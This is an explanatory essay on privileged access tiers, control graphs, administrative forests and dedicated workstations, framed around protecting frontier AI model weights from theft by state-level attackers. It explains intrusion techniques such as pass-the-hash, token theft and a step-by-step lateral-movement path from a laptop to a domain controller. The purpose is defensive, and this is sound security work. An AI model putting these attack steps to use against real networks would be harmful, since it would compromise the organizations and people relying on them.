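# Privileged access tiers, administrative workstations and just-in-time access for protecting AI model weights

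## Administrative privilege, stolen credentials and model weights

Privileged access management is the part of computer security that deals with accounts that can change a system, not just use it. An intruder who captures one such account can often go on to capture the rest, so large organizations try to limit what an intruder can do with any one account. They sort systems into tiers (groups of equal power whose credentials must never reach a less trusted group), confine administration to dedicated computers, grant powers for a limited time instead of permanently, and keep a guarded emergency route for when the normal one fails. Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, have a particular reason to adopt these practices, because training produces a set of files, the model weights, that anyone with enough privilege on the right machine can copy.

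### Accounts and tokens

An ordinary account on a company network lets its owner read mail and open some shared files. Administrative privilege is the power to change a system's settings, accounts or software, or to read data that its ordinary users cannot. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Privileged user accounts* has a similar definition, but also counts users with limited powers who can still bypass some of a system's controls. This includes people not usually considered administrators, such as someone who runs the backups, who may be able to read every file in the company without having control over anyone's account.

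Programs such as backup software and databases log in under service accounts, which belong to no particular person. According to Microsoft's *Attractive Accounts for Credential Theft*, most accounts with high privilege across large parts of a Windows network are service accounts, and a service account can be as powerful as a formal administrator account without appearing in any administrators' group.

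An access token is data that a system issues after a successful login. The user's programs send it with each request instead of the password, and anyone who obtains a copy can generally do the same until it expires. The term "credential" covers passwords, keys, tokens, and the derived forms of a password described below.

An ordinary laptop may hold few files that an intruder wants, but it usually holds credentials because of single sign-on. An employee logs in once and then reaches mail, files and servers without typing the password again. For that to work, the computer has to keep reusable credentials on disk or in memory.

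### One intrusion, step by step

*Mitigating Pass-the-Hash (PtH) Attacks and Other Credential Theft Techniques*, a Microsoft white paper (Jungles, Margosis and colleagues, 2012), described how an attacker can go from controlling one computer to controlling a company's whole network of Windows machines under Active Directory. Active Directory is Microsoft's directory service, and it holds the accounts and groups that determine who can log on to what.

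An attack can start when an employee opens a malicious attachment in a phishing message, which runs the attacker's code under her account. To read other people's credentials from the laptop's memory, the attacker also needs administrative rights on the laptop. If the company has made the employee an administrator of her own machine, the attacker has those rights immediately. Otherwise, the attacker needs another weakness, such as an unpatched flaw.

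Then a support engineer signs in to the same laptop to fix a fault, using an account that also has administrative rights over the company's servers. Windows keeps his credentials in the memory of a system process, where the attacker reads them with freely available tools. Jungles and colleagues thought attackers were likely to entice administrators onto compromised machines, and making a laptop stop working would be one way to do it.

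The attacker often now has a hash of the engineer's password, which Windows computes with a one-way function, rather than the password itself. The hash can't simply be reversed to get the password, but an older Windows login protocol called NTLM lets a user prove their identity with the hash alone. The attacker can therefore use it to log on to a server as the engineer, a technique known as pass-the-hash. This works if the attacker can reach the server over the network and the account is valid there and has the right to log on remotely. A server administrator's account normally meets the last two conditions on every server that administrator manages.

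Intruders can also move between machines using local administrator accounts, which exist separately on each machine. Windows hashes their passwords without a salt (a random value mixed in to make each hash different), so the same password gives the same hash everywhere. If a company sets one local administrator password on all its laptops, an intruder who steals the hash from one laptop can use it to access the others.

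The attacker repeats this on the server, then on one machine after another, until one holds the credentials of a domain administrator, who has power over the directory itself. This spread is called lateral movement. (Jungles and colleagues use that term only for steps between machines of equal value and call a step to a more valuable one "privilege escalation"; here lateral movement covers both.) The domain controllers, the servers that run the directory, store password hashes for every account in the domain. An attacker who controls them can act as any user or give any account new rights. If the storage system holding a model's weights takes its permissions from that directory, those rights include reading the weights. The whole sequence often takes minutes.

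A report on protecting model weights by the American research organization RAND (2024) gives examples of real intrusions that followed this route. Intruders at the Sands hotel company broke into a poorly protected test server, extracted a senior systems engineer's credentials with a tool called Mimikatz, and used them to compromise the rest of the network. The destructive program NotPetya used the same tool to pull passwords out of memory and spread by itself, with estimated costs above $10 billion.

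According to the white paper, an attacker cannot steal an account's credentials from a computer on which nobody has ever used that account. Tiers and dedicated administrative machines are mostly attempts to limit where privileged accounts are used. The paper's other observation is that logons with stolen credentials look like normal logons in the records, so defenders have to search for activity that is authorized but unexpected, which is much harder than searching for failures.

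### What has replaced the stolen hash

Pass-the-hash is an old technique that attackers still use. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, last revised in May 2026, lists several groups that analysts link to states, including APT28 and APT41, and an attempt during the destructive attacks on Poland in 2025. Microsoft is slowly withdrawing NTLM, the protocol that makes the technique possible. Gewida (2026) explains in *Advancing Windows security* that NTLM is still prevalent even though it is deprecated. Microsoft plans to turn it off by default in the next major Windows Server release and the Windows versions that accompany it, but customers will be able to turn it back on.

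Stolen credentials will still be reusable after NTLM is gone. Kerberos, the protocol that replaces it, issues tickets that attackers can also steal and reuse, a technique that MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* lists separately as "pass the ticket". A Windows feature called Credential Guard makes the theft in the laptop example considerably harder by isolating the part of the system that holds credentials in memory. However, Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Access Workstations* notes that an intruder who cannot harvest credentials directly could still install a keystroke logger and wait for the administrator to type them.

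Attackers who target cloud systems usually try to steal tokens. Microsoft defines token theft as the compromise and replay of tokens issued to a user, and notes that it works even when the user has passed multifactor authentication (a login that needs something besides the password, such as a code or a hardware key). The second factor protects only the login, and the attacker uses a token issued after it. In 2024 Microsoft estimated 39,000 such incidents a day, though it added that attacks on passwords compromised far more accounts.

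Defences against token theft leave gaps. Continuous Access Evaluation, for example, lets a service cut off a token early when an event such as an administrator disabling the account occurs. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), a security consultancy's white paper based on tests of Microsoft's cloud identity platform, found that the feature covered only 33 of the 740 Microsoft components analysed.

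### Why a copied model is a permanent loss

An intruder at an AI company may not need the directory to reach the weights. Microsoft's list of attractive accounts includes those of researchers with access to data that an attacker wants. At an AI company, that could mean a researcher with weight access, meaning the ability to read the weights directly or to run code that can.

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Nearly everything expensive about a frontier model goes into producing them, including the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. A thief avoids these costs and, according to RAND, needs only the computing power to run the model, which cost less than a cent per thousand words at the time, and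 knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that a stolen weight file is usable immediately, whereas the value of a stolen research technique depends on whether the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

A company can reset a stolen password, revoke a token and rebuild a server, but it cannot recall a stolen file. Whoever holds the file can make more copies, and the original owner's safeguards no longer apply. A developer that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse and close accounts, whereas NTIA, a US government agency that studied openly released weights, noted that monitoring is more limited once others hold them. Takedown requests only work if the recipient complies, which a foreign intelligence service presumably won't. A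 stolen model loses commercial value as newer ones overtake it, but it keeps the capabilities it had when it was stolen. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was then near the front of the field, and perhaps a second; its references are to a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Frontier model weights run to terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than the leak of a design, which an engineer can memorize. Most people who use a model don't need to read its full weights, so a company can restrict read access without stopping their work.

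### Attackers and security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5. Each includes the abilities of the ones below it and has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the same definitions in 2026.

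| Capacity | People and time | Budget for the operation | Means and access | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No existing infrastructure or access | SL1: likely to thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2: likely to thwart most such efforts |
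| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3: likely to thwart syndicates or insiders |
| OC4, standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4: likely to thwart most such operations |
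| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

The following sections use SL4 as the standard for each control. It is the lowest level meant to withstand routine operations by leading states, and RAND estimates that the top countries can each run more than 100 such operations a year. The $10 million budget for one is about an eighth of the GPT-4 training cost that RAND cites, and each further operation costs less once a state has the tools and infrastructure. SL5 would be a less useful standard because RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it.

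These levels are based on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company that installs every measure on the SL4 list has therefore met an informed estimate of the minimum, but nobody has shown that those measures would stop a state.

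### Three threats to keep apart

RAND puts criminal gangs and disgruntled employees in the same category, OC3, because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though it notes that the specific measures only partly overlap. That grouping is too coarse for judging access controls, where the attacker's credentials and privileges matter more.

An outsider with a stolen credential has a password, hash or token but no lasting control of any machine. The attacker can do whatever the account can do while the credential remains valid, and changing the password may end the access. In 2012, for example, hackers reached Dropbox users' credentials with an employee's reused password, which had leaked from LinkedIn.

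A foothold is worse than a stolen credential because the intruder has lasting control of at least one account or machine and can watch its owner work. At LastPass, which makes a password manager, attackers got into an employee's personal computer through a flaw in media software that its maker had patched more than two years earlier. They installed a keystroke logger and used the password it captured to reach sensitive company material. Changing the password would not have removed the logger. An intruder with a foothold can also wait until the owner is legitimately given temporary privileges and use them then. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intruders go undiscovered for years.

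An authorized insider doesn't need to steal credentials, because the company has already granted them access. Locking down their laptop therefore does little to stop them. The insider may be an employee with a grievance, someone who is being bribed or extorted, or someone a foreign intelligence service steered into the job. RAND's experts disagreed widely about many of the more exotic attacks but came to agree that insiders are a significant source of risk.

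An attacker can occupy more than one of these positions during a single operation. An attacker who steals a token can gain a foothold by using it to install software, and a server may be unable to distinguish an intruder who controls an engineer's laptop from the engineer.

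## Administrative tiers, from Active Directory to the cloud

The intruder in the laptop example reached the company's servers because a support engineer signed in to an employee's laptop with an account that also administered servers. Administrative tiers are rules that forbid that sign-in. Microsoft's *Mitigating Pass-the-Hash and Other Credential Theft, version 2* (Jungles, Simos and colleagues, 2014) introduced them for Windows networks, and later versions of the tiers for cloud services keep the same basic idea.

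### Three tiers and two rules

Tier 0 contains everything with direct or indirect administrative control of Active Directory, including the domain controllers and the domain administrators' accounts. Tier 1 contains the other servers, the business applications on them and the accounts that administer them. Tier 2 contains employees' computers and the accounts that administer them, such as help desk accounts. Lower-numbered tiers have more power, so a "higher" tier is one closer to Tier 0.

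Each account or machine belongs to exactly one tier, and two rules govern what can happen between tiers:

- Nothing in a lower tier may control anything in a higher one. This covers permissions in the directory, but also less visible forms of control, such as managing a software agent that runs on a higher-tier server.
- An account that controls a higher tier may not log on to a lower-tier computer, because whoever controls that computer could steal the credentials.

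Someone who works in several tiers needs a separate account, with a different password, for each. In *Securing Privileged Access for the AD Admin*, Loder (2017), a Microsoft field engineer, counted up to four accounts per person, with an ordinary one for mail and browsing and one for each tier. He accepted three accounts as a minimum for directory administrators, arguing that guidance is worthless if people find it too burdensome to follow.

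Under these rules the support engineer would have fixed the laptop with a Tier 2 account. The intruder could still have stolen that account and used it on other laptops, perhaps all of them, but the account would have had no rights on the servers. Tiers do little to stop an intruder from spreading from laptop to laptop, so Microsoft recommends combining them with random local administrator passwords and firewall rules that block connections between laptops.

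Jungles and colleagues adapted the rules from two older formal models of computer security. The Bell-LaPadula model stops secrets from flowing down to people with a lower clearance, and the Biba model stops less trusted users from altering more trusted data. The tier model applies the first rule to credentials and the second to administrative actions.

Neither rule bans all contact between tiers. A laptop has to reach a domain controller to log its user on, and a domain administrator can change a server administrator's account from a console on a domain controller. A reader of Microsoft's community blog raised a harder case, in which Tier 1 administrators sign in to a Tier 0 server to request temporary privileges. The reader thought the real purpose of the rules was to keep lower tiers from controlling higher ones and to keep higher-tier credentials from being stolen on lower-tier machines.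 By that standard the sign-in is acceptable, because it exposes a Tier 1 credential to a more trusted machine and gives the administrators no control over that machine. Australian government controls, which Microsoft maps to its own products, are stricter and also stop unprivileged accounts from logging on to privileged environments.

According to Quest's *Implementing a tiered administration model in Active Directory*, the term "log on" causes most of the confusion. Opening a command window as a domain administrator on an ordinary laptop breaks the second rule, because Windows treats it as an interactive logon and exposes the credentials to the laptop. By contrast, opening a shared folder on a file server doesn't send the server reusable credentials.

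Companies can enforce the second rule through Group Policy, which configures each computer to block logins from certain accounts, but this works only on computers that belong to the domain. They can also use a Kerberos authentication policy, under which the domain controller refuses the login. Quest recommends the Kerberos policy, partly because it can also require that a login come from a particular machine. SensePost's *From flat networks to locked up domains with tiering models* (2026), written by a consultant who attacks company networks to test them, argues that companies need technical enforcement because a tired administrator at 11 p.m. will take shortcuts. However, CISA's *Restrict Accounts with Privileged Active Directory (AD) Access from Logging into Endpoints*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, warns that removing a service account's right to log on may disrupt the services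 that depend on it.

### Tier 0 as a graph of control

Jungles and colleagues observed that attackers see a network as a graph of dependencies between computers and accounts, and that this graph grows with each credential they steal. A graph is also the easiest way to define Tier 0 exactly.

Draw a point for every account, group and machine, and an arrow from A to B whenever A controls B. Start with a core set S, made up of the domain controllers and the groups with full power over the directory. Anything with an arrow into S is Tier 0, anything with an arrow into that is Tier 0 as well, and so on until there is nothing left to add. In symbols:

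Tier 0 = S ∪ { x : there is a path x → … → s for some s in S }

The result depends on which relationships count as arrows. Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler (2023), in *What is Tier Zero*, define control as any relationship that can contribute to compromising an asset or affect whether it keeps working, including control that nobody granted on purpose. For example, when an administrator logs on to a computer, the computer holds that administrator's tickets and password hash, so it controls the account. Once the graph includes these arrows, the two rules of the tier model become a single rule that no arrow may run from a lower tier to a higher one.

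This definition includes too much, because some attacks need several things at once. A password alone won't open an account that also requires a hardware key, but Knudsen and colleagues would still protect the password as if it could. They also put the Domain Controllers group in Tier 0, although it has only one of the two permissions needed to copy password hashes out of the directory. They leave out Group Policy Creator Owners, which Microsoft lists as highly privileged, because its members can write new policies but can't apply them to any machine.

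In its original definition, Microsoft added that all Tier 0 assets effectively control each other. Knudsen and colleagues disagree, and they seem to be right, because one asset can control another without being controlled by it. The difference matters for backups, as the example below shows.

Loder warned administrators that they might have no Tier 1 or Tier 2, because everything in their network led to the directory. Most companies had no practical way to check this until 2016, when three researchers released BloodHound, a free tool that maps these paths and that both attackers and defenders can use. SpecterOps' *Tier Zero Members* explains how the commercial version draws the boundary. It starts with a default list of powerful groups, adds their members, including those of nested groups, and then adds the containers and policies that govern those objects. It reports any remaining arrow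 in the graph that crosses the boundary from outside as an attack path.

For each such arrow, the company can either move the source into Tier 0 and protect it accordingly, or remove the arrow. In *How to Define Tier-Zero Assets in Active Directory Security*, Robbins, one of BloodHound's creators, considers it practically impossible to close every route through a company's network and would concentrate on the most dangerous routes into Tier 0.

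### A domain controller on a virtual machine

Suppose a company runs its domain controller as a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical host with others. One administrator manages the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. A backup server copies the domain controller's disk every night. A monitoring agent on the domain controller reports to a central server and runs any command that server sends. The 20 people on the help desk can reset the hypervisor administrator's password, and they sign in to the company's 2,000 laptops to fix faults.

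The company's own list of Tier 0 systems might contain only the domain controller and the people who administer it. The graph has these arrows as well:

| Arrow | Why it gives control | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor → domain controller | The host can read or change the virtual machine's disk and memory | Keep it, and treat the host as Tier 0 |
| Hypervisor administrator → hypervisor | The administrator can copy or alter any virtual machine on the host | Keep it, and make the account Tier 0 |
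| Help desk → hypervisor administrator | Anyone who resets the password can log in with the new one | Cut it, so that only Tier 0 administrators can reset the password |
| Laptop → help-desk account | The laptop holds the credentials of whoever signs in to repair it | Keep it, with the help desk in Tier 2 |
| Backup server → domain controller | Its copies contain the directory's password hashes | Keep it, but use a separate Tier 0 server for these backups |
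| Monitoring server → domain controller | The agent runs commands with full power over the machine | Cut it by disabling remote commands, or use a separate Tier 0 monitoring server |

The longest path runs from a laptop to a help-desk account, then to the hypervisor administrator, the hypervisor and the domain controller. An intruder with full control of one laptop breaks something on it and waits for the help desk to sign in. The intruder then uses the stolen help-desk account to reset the hypervisor administrator's password, logs in to the hypervisor and copies the domain controller's disk, which contains the password hashes. Once the intruder controls the laptop, none of these steps requires a software flaw.

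All 2,000 laptops are therefore in Tier 0, along with the 20 help-desk accounts. Deleting one permission, the help desk's right to reset that password, takes them all out of Tier 0. Stopping help-desk staff from signing in to laptops would also break the path, but it would make the staff's work much harder. It makes sense to cut an arrow that many paths pass through and few people need.

If the administrator also logs in with a hardware key, a password reset is not enough to get into the account. But the help desk may also be able to register a replacement key, and the two together would give access.

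The arrow from the hypervisor remains as long as the domain controller is a virtual machine, but the company can weaken it with encryption. Microsoft's *Securing Privileged Access* recommends shielded virtual machines, a feature of Windows Server 2016 that encrypts a virtual machine's data and makes the machine harder for the host's administrators to attack. Moving the domain controller to a physical server would remove the hypervisor but might not solve the problem. Many servers have a small management device for remote repairs, and Jungles and colleagues treat its administrators as equivalent to domain administrators because the device in effect gives them physical access to the server.

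Security products create similar control relationships. According to Knudsen and colleagues, most of the agents that companies install to detect intruders let analysts run commands on the machine remotely, so whoever controls such a product also controls any domain controller it runs on. Microsoft tells administrators in its training material that management and security software on domain controllers doesn't really improve security if the people who run that software are poorly protected.

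Which system controls which also affects recovery. If the hypervisor and the backup server belong to the domain, the domain controller controls them, and an intruder who captures it can erase the directory and every backup. SensePost proposes a "Tier −1" for both systems, outside the domain, with local accounts whose passwords stay in a physical vault. The hypervisor would still control the domain controller, but not the reverse. Administrators would lose the convenience of logging in with their normal accounts.

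Identity-management systems, which create and remove accounts as people join and leave, are harder to classify. Quest describes one with full control at the top of the directory, which is clearly Tier 0. An intruder who captures it can reset a domain administrator's password, which is easy to notice, or more quietly apply a policy that makes the domain controller run a malicious script. Loder was less sure about a system with rights over ordinary users only. Losing it would be bad, he wrote, but the administrators would still control the directory and could recover. His reasoning fails if any of those users can read files that the company must not lose, because recovering the directory doesn't bring back a stolen file. A company with such files needs to put them in the core set S as well.

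### The separate administrative forest

An Active Directory forest is a group of one or more domains under common top-level control. Microsoft's most demanding version of tiering, the Enhanced Security Admin Environment (ESAE), moved the domain administrators' accounts into a second forest used only to administer the first. Most people call this second forest the red forest.

An administrative forest relies on a one-way trust. The production forest, where the company does its normal work, accepts logins by accounts from the administrative forest, but not the reverse. An intruder who captures a production account, even a powerful one, therefore gets no rights over the administrators' own accounts and machines. Another setting, selective authentication, lets the administrators' accounts log on only to named production machines, usually the domain controllers.

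Jungles and colleagues also recommended that these accounts have no administrative rights inside their own forest, so that someone who administers production can't loosen the restrictions on their own account. Changes to the administrative forest go through a tightly controlled offline process, which makes it harder for an intruder or a malicious insider to erase the logs.

The separation is incomplete. ERNW's *Active Directory Security Best Practices* notes that the account whose key protects the domain's Kerberos tickets has to stay in production, and service accounts most likely do too. The hypervisor running the production domain controller also stays in place, so the help-desk path in the example would still exist after a red forest was built. ERNW therefore lists tiering as a prerequisite for a red forest.

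A red forest needs its own domain controllers, workstations, updates and staff time. In its roadmap for customers, Microsoft put it in the last stage, which takes six months or more. Jungles and colleagues had warned from the start that accounts from another forest can't administer many applications. Mar-Elia, a strategist at the directory-security company Semperis, thought the overhead was large for a relatively modest gain, and pointed out that the design left out people who administer applications. ERNW judged the benefit too small for the effort in a company with one production forest, but the balance much better where several production forests shared one red forest.

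Red forests were also easy to get wrong. joeware's *ESAE (aka Red Forest) is finally dead. About time* (2020), a blog post by a veteran Active Directory specialist, describes a Microsoft consultant at a very large company telling someone to add a red-forest account to the production forest's Domain Admins group. Active Directory doesn't allow that group to have members from another domain, and the 2014 paper had explained which group to use instead.

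Microsoft dropped the design as its default advice in December 2020. In an explanation quoted by joeware, it said these projects were costly and hard to support, and protected only Active Directory administrators, using only preventive controls. Mar-Elia suspected that the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders moved from companies' own networks into their cloud services, had hurried the decision. But the attack became public that same month, so Microsoft had probably already written much of the new guidance.

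Microsoft's *Enhanced Security Admin Environment* now describes the red forest as a custom configuration for exceptional cases, typically isolated networks that can't use cloud services, such as some critical infrastructure. Companies that already run a red forest properly have no urgent need to retire it. Petri's *How Microsoft Evolved from Active Directory Red Forest* extends the exception to any organization with strict security requirements and enough money.

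Microsoft also acknowledges that it still runs a similar forest because of the "extreme security requirements" of providing cloud services. Its advice to customers therefore reflects what most of them need and can manage. A company that wants to withstand a state's intelligence service (SL4 on RAND's scale) has requirements closer to Microsoft's.

### Arguments over the retirement

joeware welcomed the change and thought the red forest had never been worth its cost. His main argument was that the design assumes a company runs its production forest badly but will somehow run the second one well. This is a fair objection for companies where the same overworked team would run both. It is weaker where the second forest has far fewer users and programs, since a small system really is easier to run well.

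One commenter on the post, who had administered large directories for 20 years, replied that tiers combined with time-limited access work well for people who understand them, and that Microsoft had withdrawn its advice only for "most organizations". The commenter was mainly defending tiers, which a company can adopt without building a second forest, while joeware had mainly objected to the forest.

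Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about where tiering applies. *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* says the model is intended only for isolated Active Directory environments that use one Microsoft product. Yet Microsoft's page on the red forest recommends a tiered approach to anyone who still has to run Active Directory on premises. Quest's author, a consultant on Microsoft's security team, says it is a mistake to think the newer guidance replaced tiering, because many companies still depend on Active Directory for most of their logins.

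People on both sides suspected a commercial motive. joeware believed that Microsoft had known about the problems for years but "didn't have something else to sell", and another commenter thought the new documents read like marketing for its cloud services. Mar-Elia found the new principles reasonable but doubted that companies that had never managed simple tiers would manage something more complicated. He would implement the old guidance first and then add cloud services.

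Adoption was poor. Microsoft reported in 2022, according to Quest, that 98% of customers hit by cyberattacks had no tiered separation of privileges in Active Directory. This is weaker evidence for tiers than it looks, because the proportion might be almost as high among customers who weren't attacked. Mar-Elia thought that most Microsoft customers had never fully implemented such measures, and in 2026 SensePost's consultant still finds unsegmented networks in most internal assessments. The criticisms of the red forest are convincing for an ordinary company, but none of them justifies letting domain administrators sign in to laptops.

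### Planes in place of tiers

The replacement, Microsoft's *Enterprise access model*, covers cloud services, outside partners and automated access as well as Active Directory. It divides systems into three "planes" and separately addresses the routes people and programs use to reach them.

| Old tier | New category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | Control plane | Identity systems and everything else that enforces who can access what, including network controls for older equipment |
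| Tier 1 | Management plane | Company-wide tools that deploy, configure and operate systems |
| Tier 1 | Data/workload plane | Individual applications and data, and the administration of each |
| Tier 2 | Access pathways | The routes that users and programs take to reach those systems |

Microsoft keeps the first rule of the tier model, telling companies to prevent lower planes from controlling higher ones. It split Tier 1 because some systems are very valuable to the business but have little technical control over other systems. The current version, *Design an enterprise access architecture*, puts data stores, models and intellectual property in the data/workload plane and calls that plane the main target of most attacks. A system's plane therefore reflects its control over other systems, and the company's most valuable files may be in the lowest plane.

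The current version also covers AI agents, which it treats much like the service identities that programs use to call one another. An agent may act on behalf of a user or work autonomously under its own identity. Microsoft wants companies to apply the same policies to agents, programs and people, and to keep privileged routes separate from general ones. It doesn't explain how to decide which plane an agent belongs to, and it warns that the architecture "isn't an implementation guide".

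By the control graph's test, an agent is in the control plane if it can change who has access to what, even if the team that built it thinks of it as an office tool. Anyone who can rewrite that agent's instructions or read its credentials is also in the control plane. An agent that works with the permissions of the engineer who started it has the same outgoing arrows in the graph as that engineer.

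The planes confused Mar-Elia when they first appeared. Microsoft had also sorted access into three security levels (enterprise, specialized and privileged) and, in his view, hadn't explained how the levels related to the planes. Companies can mostly avoid this problem by starting from the graph and using the planes to label what they find.

### Whether cloud roles separate as cleanly as forests

A red forest keeps administrators in a different directory from everyone else. In Microsoft's cloud, a company typically keeps employees, administrators and programs together in one main tenant, its own instance of the identity service Entra ID, and separates them by role. The obvious objection to replacing forests with roles is that roles leave more hidden paths to privileged access.

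Naunheim's *Defending Tier 0* describes such a path, which starts from a role that sounds like routine maintenance and leads to the control plane. A Cloud Application Administrator can manage the credentials of applications. One application, "Group Sync", has permission to change group membership across the company. The administrator gives the application a new credential, logs in as the application and adds an account to a group with access to sensitive systems.

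The same role can also be harmless. In Naunheim's second example, the administrator has it for a single application, "Group Exporter", which can only read groups. A company therefore can't classify its administrators by role name alone. It also has to know the scope of each role and the permissions of every application within that scope. TrustedSec's *Managing Privileged Roles in Microsoft Entra ID* sorts the built-in roles into three tiers by what each can do, which is a good start, but an administrator's tier can still depend on scope. Role names can also be misleading, as with Partner Tier2 Support, a built-in role that SpecterOps places in Tier Zero.

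Microsoft offers a partial remedy, the restricted management administrative unit, which protects selected users and groups from administrators whose roles cover the whole directory. Naunheim lists several gaps. The units can't contain applications or their service identities, so they don't close the "Group Sync" path at the application itself. An application with the right permission can remove the protection. The units also block the Microsoft service that grants time-limited group membership, so a company must choose between the two protections for each group.

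The objection is largely correct within a single tenant, but a single forest has the same kind of fault. By default, Active Directory's Account Operators group has full control over every user, group and computer that lacks special protection, and Knudsen and colleagues found that these usually include some Tier 0 objects. The red forest separated administrators cleanly because it was a second directory. The cloud equivalent is a second tenant, and Naunheim describes a "red tenant" that holds the administrators' accounts, roles and devices. It would presumably bring back some of the cost and complexity that led Microsoft to drop the red forest.

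Moving to the cloud also changes who controls the hypervisor. The provider runs the machines under the identity service, so its administrators replace the company's own hypervisor administrator in the graph, and the company can't inspect or remove that arrow. Microsoft kept its own red forest, and customers that gave theirs up on Microsoft's advice now partly depend on it.

Many companies still copy user accounts from Active Directory into the cloud, which adds another attack path. Naunheim shows that, in some configurations, the account that does the copying can take over a cloud-only administrator account. SpecterOps therefore counts the synchronization server among the systems that are almost always Tier 0. A company that leaves it in Tier 1 gives its server administrators a possible route to the whole tenant.

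## The clean source principle and dedicated administrative workstations

Tier rules limit where an administrator's account may log on, but a domain administrator still has to work from some computer. Microsoft uses the clean source principle to decide which computers are trustworthy enough. The principle "requires all security dependencies to be as trustworthy as the object being secured" (*Success criteria for privileged access strategy*). A security dependency is anything that controls the object, which in the control graph means anything with an arrow into it.

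### From the principle to the workstation

If T(x) stands for how trustworthy x is, the principle requires:

T(x) ≥ T(y) whenever x → y

The condition holds for each arrow, so it also holds along any path. If x controls y and y controls z, x must be at least as trustworthy as z. Petri follows one such path back from a domain controller, through its administrators' accounts and workstations, to the hardware of those workstations and the media used to install Windows. All of these need the same protection as the domain controller. The tier model is a coarse version of this condition, in which T can take only three values.

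The principle applies to each dependency separately, so it doesn't account for how many there are. Suppose a domain controller has ten dependencies, and each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that an intruder compromises at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Even if all ten satisfy the principle, the domain controller is almost ten times as exposed as it would be with one. Removing a dependency can therefore help as much as strengthening one, and much of the work of building a privileged access workstation (PAW), a locked-down computer used only for sensitive work, is removing things.

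Companies also have to decide how far back to follow the path. Microsoft treats a rigorous review of every component in the supply chain as optional, appropriate for organizations that face highly sophisticated attackers but a lower priority than its other recommendations. A company aiming for SL4 faces such attackers. Even for that company, the path has to end somewhere, in practice with a manufacturer it decides to trust.

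### Why a strong login is not enough

Suppose an administrator logs in with a hardware key on a laptop that an intruder controls. The key resists phishing and proves to the server that the administrator is present, so the server opens a session and then acts on whatever the laptop sends. Even if the server accepts the session's token only from that laptop, so that a stolen token won't work elsewhere, the intruder can send commands from the laptop while the administrator is reading something else.

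A session is therefore no more trustworthy than the device where it begins. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* says that further checks during a session can add assurance, but the security of the originating device always limits that assurance.

Asking for the second factor later in the session helps a little. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Secure Administration* (2015), last updated in 2021, compares asking for it at the workstation, at the jump server (an intermediate machine that administrators must pass through) and on the system being administered. It recommends all three, but only the check on the administered system happens at the moment of the privileged action. That check gives an intruder fewer opportunities, but it doesn't stop one who waits for the administrator to start a task and then changes the command, because the administrator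 approves what the compromised laptop displays. A separate trusted device that displayed the exact command before approval would solve this, but that device would also have to meet the clean source principle.

### Four hard cases

When an engineer reaches a jump server from an everyday laptop, an intruder on the laptop can see the jump server's screen and type into it. Many companies allow this arrangement and count it as separation. ETSI's *Privileged Access Workstations; Part 2* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, calls it "browse up" and rejects it, whether the engineer connects through a jump server or a VPN (an encrypted connection into the company network).

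The jump server still gives the company one place to log administrative work and blocks direct connections from laptops to servers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that administrators connect to it with an unprivileged account and then switch to a privileged one, so the laptop doesn't store the privileged account's hash. However, a keystroke logger on the laptop can still capture the privileged password if the administrator types it. The jump server satisfies the clean source principle only if administrators reach it from PAWs. Petri's *Why Privileged Access Workstations Are Important* gives the order as PAW, then jump server, then target.

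Products that grant administrative powers on request have the same problem, since an intruder on the requesting laptop can use those powers too. Some vendors claim their products make up for a less secure device, but Microsoft disagrees, citing its experience investigating incidents.

Running an administrative virtual machine on an everyday laptop violates the clean source principle. The laptop's operating system controls the virtual machine and handles its keyboard and screen, so an intruder who takes control of the laptop also controls the administrative session. The reverse arrangement, in which the physical machine is the PAW and the everyday desktop is a virtual machine, follows the principle. A malicious attachment opened in the everyday desktop would have to exploit a flaw in the virtualization software to reach the administrative side.

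The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers every virtual arrangement weaker than two physical machines, but ranks them for companies that accept the risk:

1. Both desktops run on remote servers, and the administrator reaches them from a thin client, a simple terminal that displays a remote desktop.
2. The PAW is physical and the everyday desktop is virtual, preferably on a remote server.
3. The everyday computer is physical and the PAW is virtual. The agency marks this "not preferred", because an intruder can use keystroke logging or stolen hashes to move from the everyday computer into the PAW.

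The first choice lets the company rebuild the administrative desktop from a clean copy after each use, which removes anything an intruder installed there. But an intruder who controlled the thin client would see the keystrokes for both desktops, so the company has to protect the thin client as carefully as it would a PAW. The thin client is easier to protect than a laptop because it runs so little software.

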